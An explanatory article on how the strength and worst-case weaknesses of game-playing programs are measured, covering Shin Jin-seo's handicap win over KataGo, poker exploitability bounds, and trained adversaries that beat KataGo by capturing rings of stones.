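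Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in Seoul on July 17, 19 and 21, 2026, taking a two-stone handicap. According to *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), Shin said beforehand that winning an even game against today's programs was impossible. He expected three stones to favour him and thought two were worth trying. He received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car worth about 100 million won if he won at least twice.

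The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours per game followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) adds that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin had never beaten a program in practice games with a two-stone handicap.

KataGo won the first game by resignation. Its opening surprised Shin, who felt his preparation had gone to waste within two moves. He had hoped to hold on if he still led by about 13 points in the middle of the game, but KataGo reduced his lead, and he never recovered from a small mistake at move 90. For the second game, he chose an opening with a long, well-studied sequence that settles a large area early and leaves less of the board to fight over. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the two stones at about 17 points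 and reports that Shin kept enough of that advantage to win by 4½ after nearly five hours. He won the third game by 11½ points and the match 2–1.

信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin started the third game 18½ points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. That figure presumably assumes that both sides play at a program's level from then on. KataGo had overcome the same head start four days earlier, so Shin's real chance must have been well below 99%.

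The match suggests that two stones and much more thinking time roughly made up for KataGo's advantage on that hardware. Three games are too few to locate the balance point precisely: Shin's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%, and his practice record suggests a larger gap than the match does. Results with other handicaps would narrow it down, and 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as wanting to try again from a less favourable start. Black could, for example, play first without extra stones or the usual compensation to White.

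A handicap also changes what the program has to be good at. A program that chooses moves only by their estimated chance of winning has little to guide it when it starts far behind, since almost every move has a similarly low chance. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points, so it can choose a move that recovers two points over one that recovers none. Another program as strong as KataGo in even games might do much worse when giving two stones. The human's task changes as well. Shin could avoid fights and protect his lead, which would make little sense in an even game.

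Some headlines left out the handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the two stones in its title, and its opening calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although other people had already beaten it without a handicap by using the adversary's trick. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) includes the handicap in its headline and makes the narrower claim that Shin, with two stones, was the first to beat KataGo in an official game. Two days later, the headline of the same reporter's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* announced a complete victory in the final game without mentioning the handicap. A reader who saw only that headline could easily conclude that KataGo was no longer superhuman at Go, even though the organisers had offered the stones because everyone involved, including Shin, agreed that it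 was.

### Chess without a knight

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by removing one of its own pieces before the game. Between two grandmasters, an extra knight would normally decide the game. Leela Chess Zero, a public engine that learned by self-play as AlphaZero did, has versions trained to play without a knight, a rook or the queen. Grandmasters have played the knight-odds version online, and it has won most of the games in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes.

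Against perfect play, the side without the knight would almost certainly lose, so these wins depend on human mistakes. An ordinary engine chooses the move that does best against the strongest replies, so when it starts a knight down, it evaluates nearly every line as lost and may simplify into an endgame that any grandmaster can win. Leela's odds versions keep the position complicated, where people are more likely to go wrong. An engine could lead the rating lists for even games and be much worse at winning from a knight down.

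The wins are good evidence that Leela's lead over grandmasters in blitz is worth about a knight or more. The lead is probably smaller in slow games, because a grandmaster with two hours to think makes fewer of the mistakes that let Leela overcome the handicap.

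## Calculated bounds on how much a program can lose

Matches, ratings and handicap games measure a program only against the opponents who played it. For some games, a computer can calculate how the program would do against the best possible opponent. The usual measure is exploitability, the amount above the game's fair value that this opponent can win against a fixed strategy.

Write *u*(π, *o*) for the average amount that a strategy π wins per round against an opponent *o*. Write *v* for the value of the game, meaning the average that a perfect player in the same seat can guarantee. Then

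Exploitability(π) = *v* − min *u*(π, *o*), over every possible strategy *o*

An opponent strategy that reaches this minimum is a best response to π. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players also take turns in each seat, *v* is zero, and exploitability is the amount a best response wins per round.

Suppose somebody plays rock-paper-scissors for £1 a round and chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.40 − 0.30 = £0.10 a round. Always playing rock gains 0.30 − 0.30 = £0, and always playing scissors loses £0.10. No mixture of the three gains more than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is £0.10 a round. An opponent who chooses each move with equal probability would break even on average, so even a million rounds against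 that opponent would not reveal the player's bias in the score.

### What a Nash equilibrium guarantees

The player can remove the weakness by choosing each option a third of the time. If both players do so, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player using it at least the value of the game. The opponent can't gain by switching strategies, and since the opponent's gain is the player's loss, no switch can leave the player worse off. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the player's strategy.

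A program with very low exploitability can win less on average against weak opponents than a less cautious one. In rock-paper-scissors, the random player wins nothing on average, even from somebody who always plays rock. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to use its memory of earlier hands in Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with a six-card deck. It won about 1 big blind per hand from a set of deliberately flawed opponents, while a similar program without that memory, trained only against versions of itself, won about half as much.

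With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Imagine that three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them £1. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails, because a player who switched alone would pay £2. But a player who chooses tails while the other two choose heads loses £2 every round, although all three are following equilibrium strategies. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium if everyone does it, but a random chooser loses an average of £1 a round if the other two both pick heads, even by coincidence.

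Five opponents at a six-player poker table can likewise hurt the sixth by jointly changing how they play. A calculation that Pluribus was close to an equilibrium would therefore not have shown that it was safe from such losses. *Beyond Reasoning* makes this point about multiplayer games and gives it as a reason to judge programs mainly by their results against strong humans.

### Checkers and Cepheus

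The strongest evidence about worst-case performance comes from solved games. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three meanings of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value from the starting position is known, weakly solved when a strategy that secures that value is also known, and strongly solved when the best play is known from every legal position, including those a perfect player would never reach.

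Checkers shows the difference between beating people and solving a game. The program Chinook won a world championship title in 1994, which was good evidence that it could beat the best humans. In 2007, its developers weakly solved the game by proving that perfect play leads to a draw and finding a strategy that never does worse, so no human can beat it, however long they prepare.

Poker needs a different method because players can't see each other's cards. Bowling and colleagues built Cepheus to play heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Cepheus improved by repeated self-play. At each decision, it kept a running total of regret for every option, which is how much more it would have won by choosing that option there every time. It chose options in proportion to their regret and reset negative totals to zero, so that an option that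 had looked bad could return as soon as it proved useful. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 machines, the researchers calculated that the best response, the strategy that wins the most against Cepheus, would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved, and they define the word by a human lifetime of play. Somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. To detect a loss with 95% confidence, its average size must be at least

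1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1 mbb per hand

Cepheus is just under that threshold. After a lifetime of play against a perfect opponent, it would still have at least a one-in-20 chance of being ahead.

The same calculation can measure earlier programs, and it gives a very different picture from their match results.

| Program | Average loss to a best response (mbb per hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
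|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | – |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, yet a best response would have won 235 mbb per hand from it, nearly five times the margin that professionals consider sizable. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was far more exploitable. Its developers had solved a more detailed model of the game in separate fragments, which improved its ordinary play but did not guarantee that the fragments fitted together. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011 and did no better against Cepheus. A developer who looked only at match results would have missed these differences in exploitability. An ordinary 100,000-hand match has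 a margin of error of 31 mbb, larger than any loss in the right-hand column.

The bound doesn't measure how much Cepheus wins from people, so Bowling and colleagues also let website visitors play it. They ranked the regular players on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so luck in the ranking would not carry over into the result. The top fifth lost 87 mbb per hand.

### Local best response

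No-limit hold'em allows thousands of bet sizes. The two-player version used in the annual computer poker competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute, local best response. It plays real hands against a program while asking that program what it would do with every hand it could hold:

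1. At the start, every two-card hand the program could hold is equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.
3. For each possible bet, it calculates the chance *f* that the program folds and the chance *w* of winning at the end if the program doesn't.
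4. It makes the bet with the highest expected winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again, or folds if nothing has a positive value.

When there is no earlier bet to match, a bet of size *b* into a pot of size *P* is worth

*fP* + (1 − *f*) × [*w*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*)*b*]

For example, suppose the pot and the bet are both 4 big blinds, the program folds half the time, and the bettor wins 30% of the hands it calls. The bet is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4) = 1.8 big blinds, even though the bettor usually loses when the program calls.

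Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 competition. All four lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand to local best response, over four times the 750 that a player loses by always folding. Yet their developers were among the best in the field, and the top three programs in 2016 had finished within 24 mbb of each other in their matches. The four programs lost so much mainly because they sorted similar hands into groups and played every hand in a group the same way. Most of the losses remained when local best response used only bet sizes that the programs had prepared for.

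These figures are lower bounds. Local best response plays by the rules of poker, so it can never win more than a true best response, but it may win much less. Against the same program, Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 mbb per hand when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round of betting. It won less with early betting because it committed chips before it had much information about the program's cards.

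For another test, Lisý and Bowling built a program that did not group its cards but considered only two bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb per hand when limited to the same two sizes, although a full best response under that limit would have won 90. When it could choose from 56 sizes, local best response won 2,403. Someone who had run only the two-size test might have concluded that the program had no weakness.

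DeepStack did much better on this test than the older programs. It recalculates its strategy during each hand instead of looking up a plan for a group of similar hands. When Moravčík and colleagues ran local best response against it, the method lost by more than 350 mbb per hand. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked its predecessors' large weaknesses, but it doesn't put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, for the reason the two-size program illustrates.

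Brown and Sandholm have not published a comparable test of the full Libratus or Pluribus. They calculated exploitability for Libratus's methods in smaller poker games, where those methods did well, but the evidence for both complete programs comes from their matches.

### Learning to exploit a fixed program

Local best response works only in poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022) replaces its poker rules with a neural network and tree search, which together form an exploiter that learns to beat one fixed opponent. The exploiter's search predicts the opponent's replies using the opponent's own move probabilities. The opponent starts with little search and gets more as the exploiter improves, because an exploiter that loses every game has little to learn from.

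They tried this on a replica of AlphaZero playing Go. The exploiter won 90% of its games when the replica used no search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. If the players alternate colours, the fair score in Go is 50%, so the replica's exploitability was at least 40 percentage points without search and at least 15 with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

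Programs that look equal in ordinary games can differ in how often they lose to an exploiter, an opponent trained specifically to beat them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) compares two programs that play this card game. ByteRL, the 2022 competition champion, chooses moves without search, while Rubin's new program searches. The new program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained a separate exploiter against each program. The exploiters won 90.1% of their games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the new program.

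The comparison is imperfect. Rubin fixed the players' decks and tested only the battles. The new program knew its opponent's deck when it faced the exploiter, but not when it scored 50.5%, and it used much less search against the exploiter than in its official games against ByteRL. Both exploiters' results are also lower bounds, so the true difference in exploitability could be larger or smaller than 28 points. But both attacks followed the same procedure until they stopped improving, so the result is reasonable evidence that ByteRL is easier to exploit by this method.

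*Beyond Reasoning* applies a similar test to Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. Each player in this game holds private digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands, until the others challenge a bid. In a small two-player version, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite humans and 44% of 1,000 hands against a program trained to exploit it. The first result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is consistent with equal skill. The second is precise enough to show a real weakness, which can lose Solly at least 12% of the stake per hand.

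In the three-player version, an exploiter won about a quarter of the stake per round against two copies of Solly. Because that test allows only one player to deviate, it can't show how Solly would do against two opponents who changed their play together. Solly gained 0.17 of the stake per hand against pairs of elite humans, but with a standard error of 0.15, that result is too uncertain to show that it was better than they were.

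### A prepared champion at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to calculate exactly how much a program can lose. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, instead invited Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, to look for weaknesses in their program, Ataraxos. They told him that it would not adapt to him, spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 per win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

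This was a harder test than the one DeepMind gave its earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, which won 42 of 50 games on a website. As Sokota and colleagues point out, those opponents did not know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to try the same trick twice. DeepNash later lost nine of its 28 demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, where most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

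Niemeijer had even more practice at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He lost a 50-game series to a version of Ataraxos without search, 26–21 with three draws. He then lost another to the full version, 31–14 with five draws, although both versions arranged their pieces the same way. These results are strong evidence that an expert can't easily find an exploit in a few weeks. They don't settle whether a trained exploiter could find one, as one did against the AlphaZero replica.

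### Superhuman and perfect play

In a solved game, a tester can check each of a program's moves. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small programs by AlphaZero's method and compared their choices with those of exact solvers. One game was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In 60 games against itself, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every game, and the first usually came within the opening two moves. From randomly chosen positions, it matched the solver 59% of the time.

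Some of those mistakes were harmless. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so a slower win counts as an error. But in the game that Kong and colleagues trace in detail, the position changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost.

Their other game was Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square from a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying every move on the opposite arm. In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the programs found a winning move whenever one existed. On a 10-by-11 board, where that strategy doesn't work, the program got the first move wrong in all 60 games and chose correctly 47% of the time overall.

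Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. The program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10-by-11 Chomp board and 34 of 60 on a 9-by-10 board, but it still played no Connect Four games perfectly. The results show that self-play can leave a program with strong habits that are wrong, even in games small enough for a computer to solve. They can't show how strong a superhuman player of either game would be, because none of these programs were tested against people.

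### What it costs to find the winning line

Exploitability is less informative in chess and Go than in poker. A poker mistake that costs 10 big blinds and comes up once in 1,000 hands adds about 10 mbb to a program's exploitability, so better programs get lower scores. In chess or Go, a single mistake can turn a draw or a win into a loss. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone who knows a sequence that leads it into such a mistake can repeat the sequence and win every time. A beginner's program and the strongest engine can therefore both have the worst possible exploitability score.

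A program can make a memorised sequence less useful by varying its moves. Varying them protects it much less against a general plan that works whatever the program replies, so such a plan is a more serious exploit than a memorised sequence.

For these games, it is more useful to measure how much computing it takes to find a way to win. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an attack on a Go program by how often it wins and how much computing it takes to train and run. Without the second measure, somebody could train a stronger Go program for longer and call it an attack, even though its wins would show only that the first program wasn't the best possible. Wang and colleagues also look for a cycle like the one among their adversary, KataGo and amateurs, because it suggests a specific weakness rather than a difference in general strength.

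The effort needed to find an exploit determines which claims it refutes. An exploit that an amateur finds in an evening refutes almost any claim that people can't beat the program. If the search takes months on a large computing cluster, it leaves open whether an unaided human could have found the exploit. But once someone has found it, others can copy it from a published game if it is simple enough to learn.

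## A trained opponent that beats a top Go program

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a small Go program solely to beat KataGo. One of them, commenting on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, called it the first exploit, as far as the team knew, that consistently beats top programs with substantial search and doesn't rely on replaying a fixed sequence of moves. The first version of *Approximate Exploitability*, from 2020, describes an earlier exploiter that came close. It beat an AlphaZero-style Go program by taking advantage of how computers score finished games. But the program it beat had shown its strength only against two older Go programs, whereas KataGo was the strongest one available to the public.

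### Training against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's neural network any board position and read its output. They chose not to use the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, although these are public. The network was frozen, so it learned nothing from the games it lost. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

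KataGo had learned by self-play, but the adversary played all its training games against KataGo, a method that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Like the exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability*, the adversary predicts its opponent's replies from the opponent's own move probabilities. An ordinary Go program uses its own network for this, which makes sense only if the opponent plays as it does. Where the adversary is to move, its search follows the move with the highest value of

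*V* + α × *p* × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*)

Here *V* is the average result the search has estimated for the move so far, and *p* is the probability the adversary's network gives it. *N* is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, *n* is the number of those that follow the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with good estimated results, and the second favours promising moves that the search has hardly examined. When it is KataGo's turn, the search samples a reply from KataGo's move probabilities.

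This method predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. It predicts better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they used the first method for their main results.

The adversary's network started with random weights, which encouraged it to explore strange strategies but also meant that it almost always lost at first. Using KataGo's own training method partly solved this problem, because that method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game. A network can learn to predict these even from games it loses.

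Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents, to train the adversary that eventually beat KataGo at full strength. The adversary started against an early KataGo network that used no search, and moved on to a later network whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, they raised the required win rate to 75% and increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

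Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games, roughly 1 million compared with 57 million. Each game took more computing because KataGo searched so deeply in the later stages of the adversary's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

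### The passing trick

The first weakness Wang and colleagues found involves the end of the game. A Go game ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few stones inside KataGo's area. It then waits for KataGo to pass, and passes too.

Two human players would agree at this point that the scattered stones were dead, meaning KataGo could capture them at any time, and KataGo would win easily. The computer rules that Wang and colleagues used are stricter. An empty region counts for a player only if any opposing stones it touches could not survive even if their owner made every remaining move. The scattered stones could survive in that case, so most of KataGo's area counts for neither player, and the adversary wins with its corner.

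Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In a separate set of 250 games, its network estimated a chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move in every game. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. Training this adversary took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

In the discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, several Go players objected that the trick exploited a technicality, since KataGo had played sensibly by human standards and lost only because of the scoring. A co-author of the paper replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its network receives the rules as an input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. The network therefore made a mistake under the rules it was playing by.

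The trick is much weaker evidence about KataGo at full strength, because a little search prevents it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues first reported that the adversary won more than 80% of games against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. A participant in the online discussion said that David Wu, KataGo's creator, could reproduce the network's mistake but found that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. When Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% against KataGo with 8 visits per move. When the adversary used the search that takes more compute and predicts KataGo fully, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

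*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the weakness may have lasted for years because it doesn't affect games under human rules. If people had been able to win by exploiting it, someone might have found and fixed it much earlier.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when no further move could help it. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 46% of the games between them, and it beat the passing adversary in all 1,000 games. The team repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different and far more serious weakness.

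A group of stones in Go stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to one of its stones. The opponent captures it by filling them all. The new adversary wins by capturing a large group that forms a ring:

1. It places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
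4. KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape, and the adversary captures it.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. Its estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10 because the adversary's opening was so poor. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to encircle the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until the adversary's 189th move. The expert thought someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move.

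KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is far too late to respond, so a person relying on the estimate would get no useful warning.

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in its games against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
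|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

More search helps KataGo, but the last two intervals overlap so much that the drop from 82% to 72% could be luck. To finish in a reasonable time, KataGo also had to split its ten million visits among 1,024 parallel threads, which probably weakened it somewhat. Ten million visits is still far more than people normally use. It takes over an hour per move on expensive home equipment and is about a hundred times the search ELF OpenGo used to beat four professionals 20–0.

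To find out how much search would fix KataGo's mistakes, Wang and colleagues found the last position it could still have won in games it had lost. In ten such positions from games against an earlier adversary, KataGo had chosen wrongly with 1,600 visits, but it chose correctly in eight of them with 500,000. The finished adversary, which had trained against deeper search, set longer traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched less. In five games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, Wang and colleagues gave it a billion visits at its last chance, and it still chose a losing move every time.

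Strange play alone isn't enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried several simple strategies, such as placing stones at random, filling the board from the edge inwards and mirroring KataGo's moves. The best of them won 45% of its games as White when the original KataGo played without search, but none worked well once KataGo had four visits per move. The adversary also needed long training. About 40% of the way through, it was winning with a different strategy, surrounding a large group with stones that KataGo could have captured. This beat KataGo without search but almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

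An early, much weaker KataGo network survived this trick more often than the newest one. The team's expert suspects the early network didn't detect the trap either. Like many beginners, it made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of these happened to save the group.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs had enough search to beat a superhuman version of KataGo most of the time. The samples are small, so the true win rates could plausibly be from 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. But the adversary loses to novices, so it should almost never beat either program, and it won these games the same way it beat KataGo, by capturing a ring of stones.

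The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo probably understate how vulnerable they are. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Wu tested both programs and MiniGo on positions with rings and found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. An adversary trained against one of these programs would probably win far more often.

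People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS, a Go website. He won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

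Pelrine also beat the same program after giving it three, five and then nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would almost certainly beat any opponent. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't beat them. At 4,096 visits per move, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Gleave and colleagues report that other players have since used the method against more programs, including Fine Art, a strong Chinese program.

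These wins show that the adversary's method is simple enough for a person to reproduce, though it takes some skill. A player has to keep the inner group alive long enough, stop the ring from breaking out, and hold enough of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The adversary plays ordinary Go badly. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice, beat it by 36½ points as Black and 65½ as White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. Wang and colleagues then put the ring-capturing adversary on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponents', which may have held it back. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

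### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. Information from further away has to travel one step at a time through many layers.

The network has to count a group's liberties, and Wu suggests that it learned to do this by adding them up along the connected stones. At each stone, a layer can take the total arriving from the east, add any liberty next to that stone, and pass the new total west. Other layers can do the same in the opposite direction. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because the count from each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

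Because a ring has no end, the network can keep adding around it and count the same liberties again. If a ring has six liberties, counting around it twice gives twelve. The group then looks much safer than it is, which would explain why KataGo does not respond to the danger. Very small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly in training.

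There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that double counting can't be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that KataGo's evaluation becomes correct in many of the problem positions if somebody edits the board to break the ring, even when the inner group is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, changing one or two stones in ways that barely affected the game, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. They traced the difference to a few parts of the network's 26th layer, while earlier layers reacted much less.

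These tests don't directly show the network counting liberties twice. Wu was over 70% confident that the main cause is a convolutional network combined with too few examples of large rings. Retraining supports the idea that a lack of examples contributes. Wu began adding such positions to a small share of KataGo's training games in December 2022, and its judgement of many of them improved within two months, although *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes later adversaries that still beat it. The role of the convolutional network is less certain, because *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's summary, reports that the attack also works on a Go program built with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant points.

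### Why ordinary games hide the flaw

Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

Suppose that a ring matters in a share *f* of a program's games, and that the program wins a share *w* of the others. If it would also win a share *w* of the ring games by handling them properly, but actually loses them all, its overall win rate is

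(1 − *f*) × *w* + *f* × 0 = *w* − *fw*

The flaw therefore costs the program *fw*. Since *w* can't exceed 1, the cost can't exceed *f*, which Wu puts below 0.1 percentage points. A program that wins 90% of its other games would drop to no less than 89.91%. Against an equally strong opponent, it would drop from 50% to no less than 49.95%, or about a third of an Elo point. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 0.05 points takes

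(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0005)² ≈ 3.8 million games

A match would almost certainly miss the flaw altogether. In 20 games, the chance that even one such ring appears is below 2%.

Self-play hides this mistake even better, because both copies of the program misjudge the ring in the same way. When one loses because of the mistake, the other wins, so the average score stays at 50%. Training can still correct the network's estimates when a ring game's result contradicts them, but these games are so rare that the correction is tiny compared with everything else the network is learning. Wu thinks counting liberties correctly around a ring would require a more complicated method and more of the network's capacity, for a benefit that almost never appears.

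An opponent who knows about the flaw can raise *f* from below 0.1% to nearly 100%. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but played the wrong move, sometimes because it had predicted KataGo's reply without search. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though often with moves it might have played anyway to protect a large lead.

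KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their trained adversaries did.

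## Whether the weakness survives repair and appears in other games

After Wu added examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training, later networks stopped losing to the original adversary. That doesn't show the weakness is gone, because an attacker can train a new adversary against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against three kinds of repair.

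Researchers trying to repair the weakness thought Go would be a favourable place to succeed. KataGo is far stronger than people at ordinary play, and an opponent can attack it only by making legal moves. In image recognition, making a program harder to fool can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, but Go has no such conflict. Even a novice can learn from a short explanation how to stop the ring attack.

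### How to define a robust Go program

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. They imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the program play and lets a human choose certain moves. If the human can consistently turn losses into wins this way, the program isn't human-robust. The observer decides only when the human steps in, and the human has to find the right move without knowing what happens next. The move must also be intentional. Some beginners, for example, rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can ruin an attack by accident, but they stop doing this once they learn not to waste moves.

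Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing that can produce an adversary with a given win rate, using no more search than the program does. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this amount, because somebody may later find a method that needs less. Even without experiments, we know that producing an adversary that wins half its games never has to take more computing than training the program did, because a copy of the program would win half its games against it. If an adversary takes far less than that to train, it has probably found a specific weakness.

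Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, the tester also measures how much extra search helps the program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps less against the adversary than against the fixed copy, the program is poor at correcting the kind of mistake the adversary exploits.

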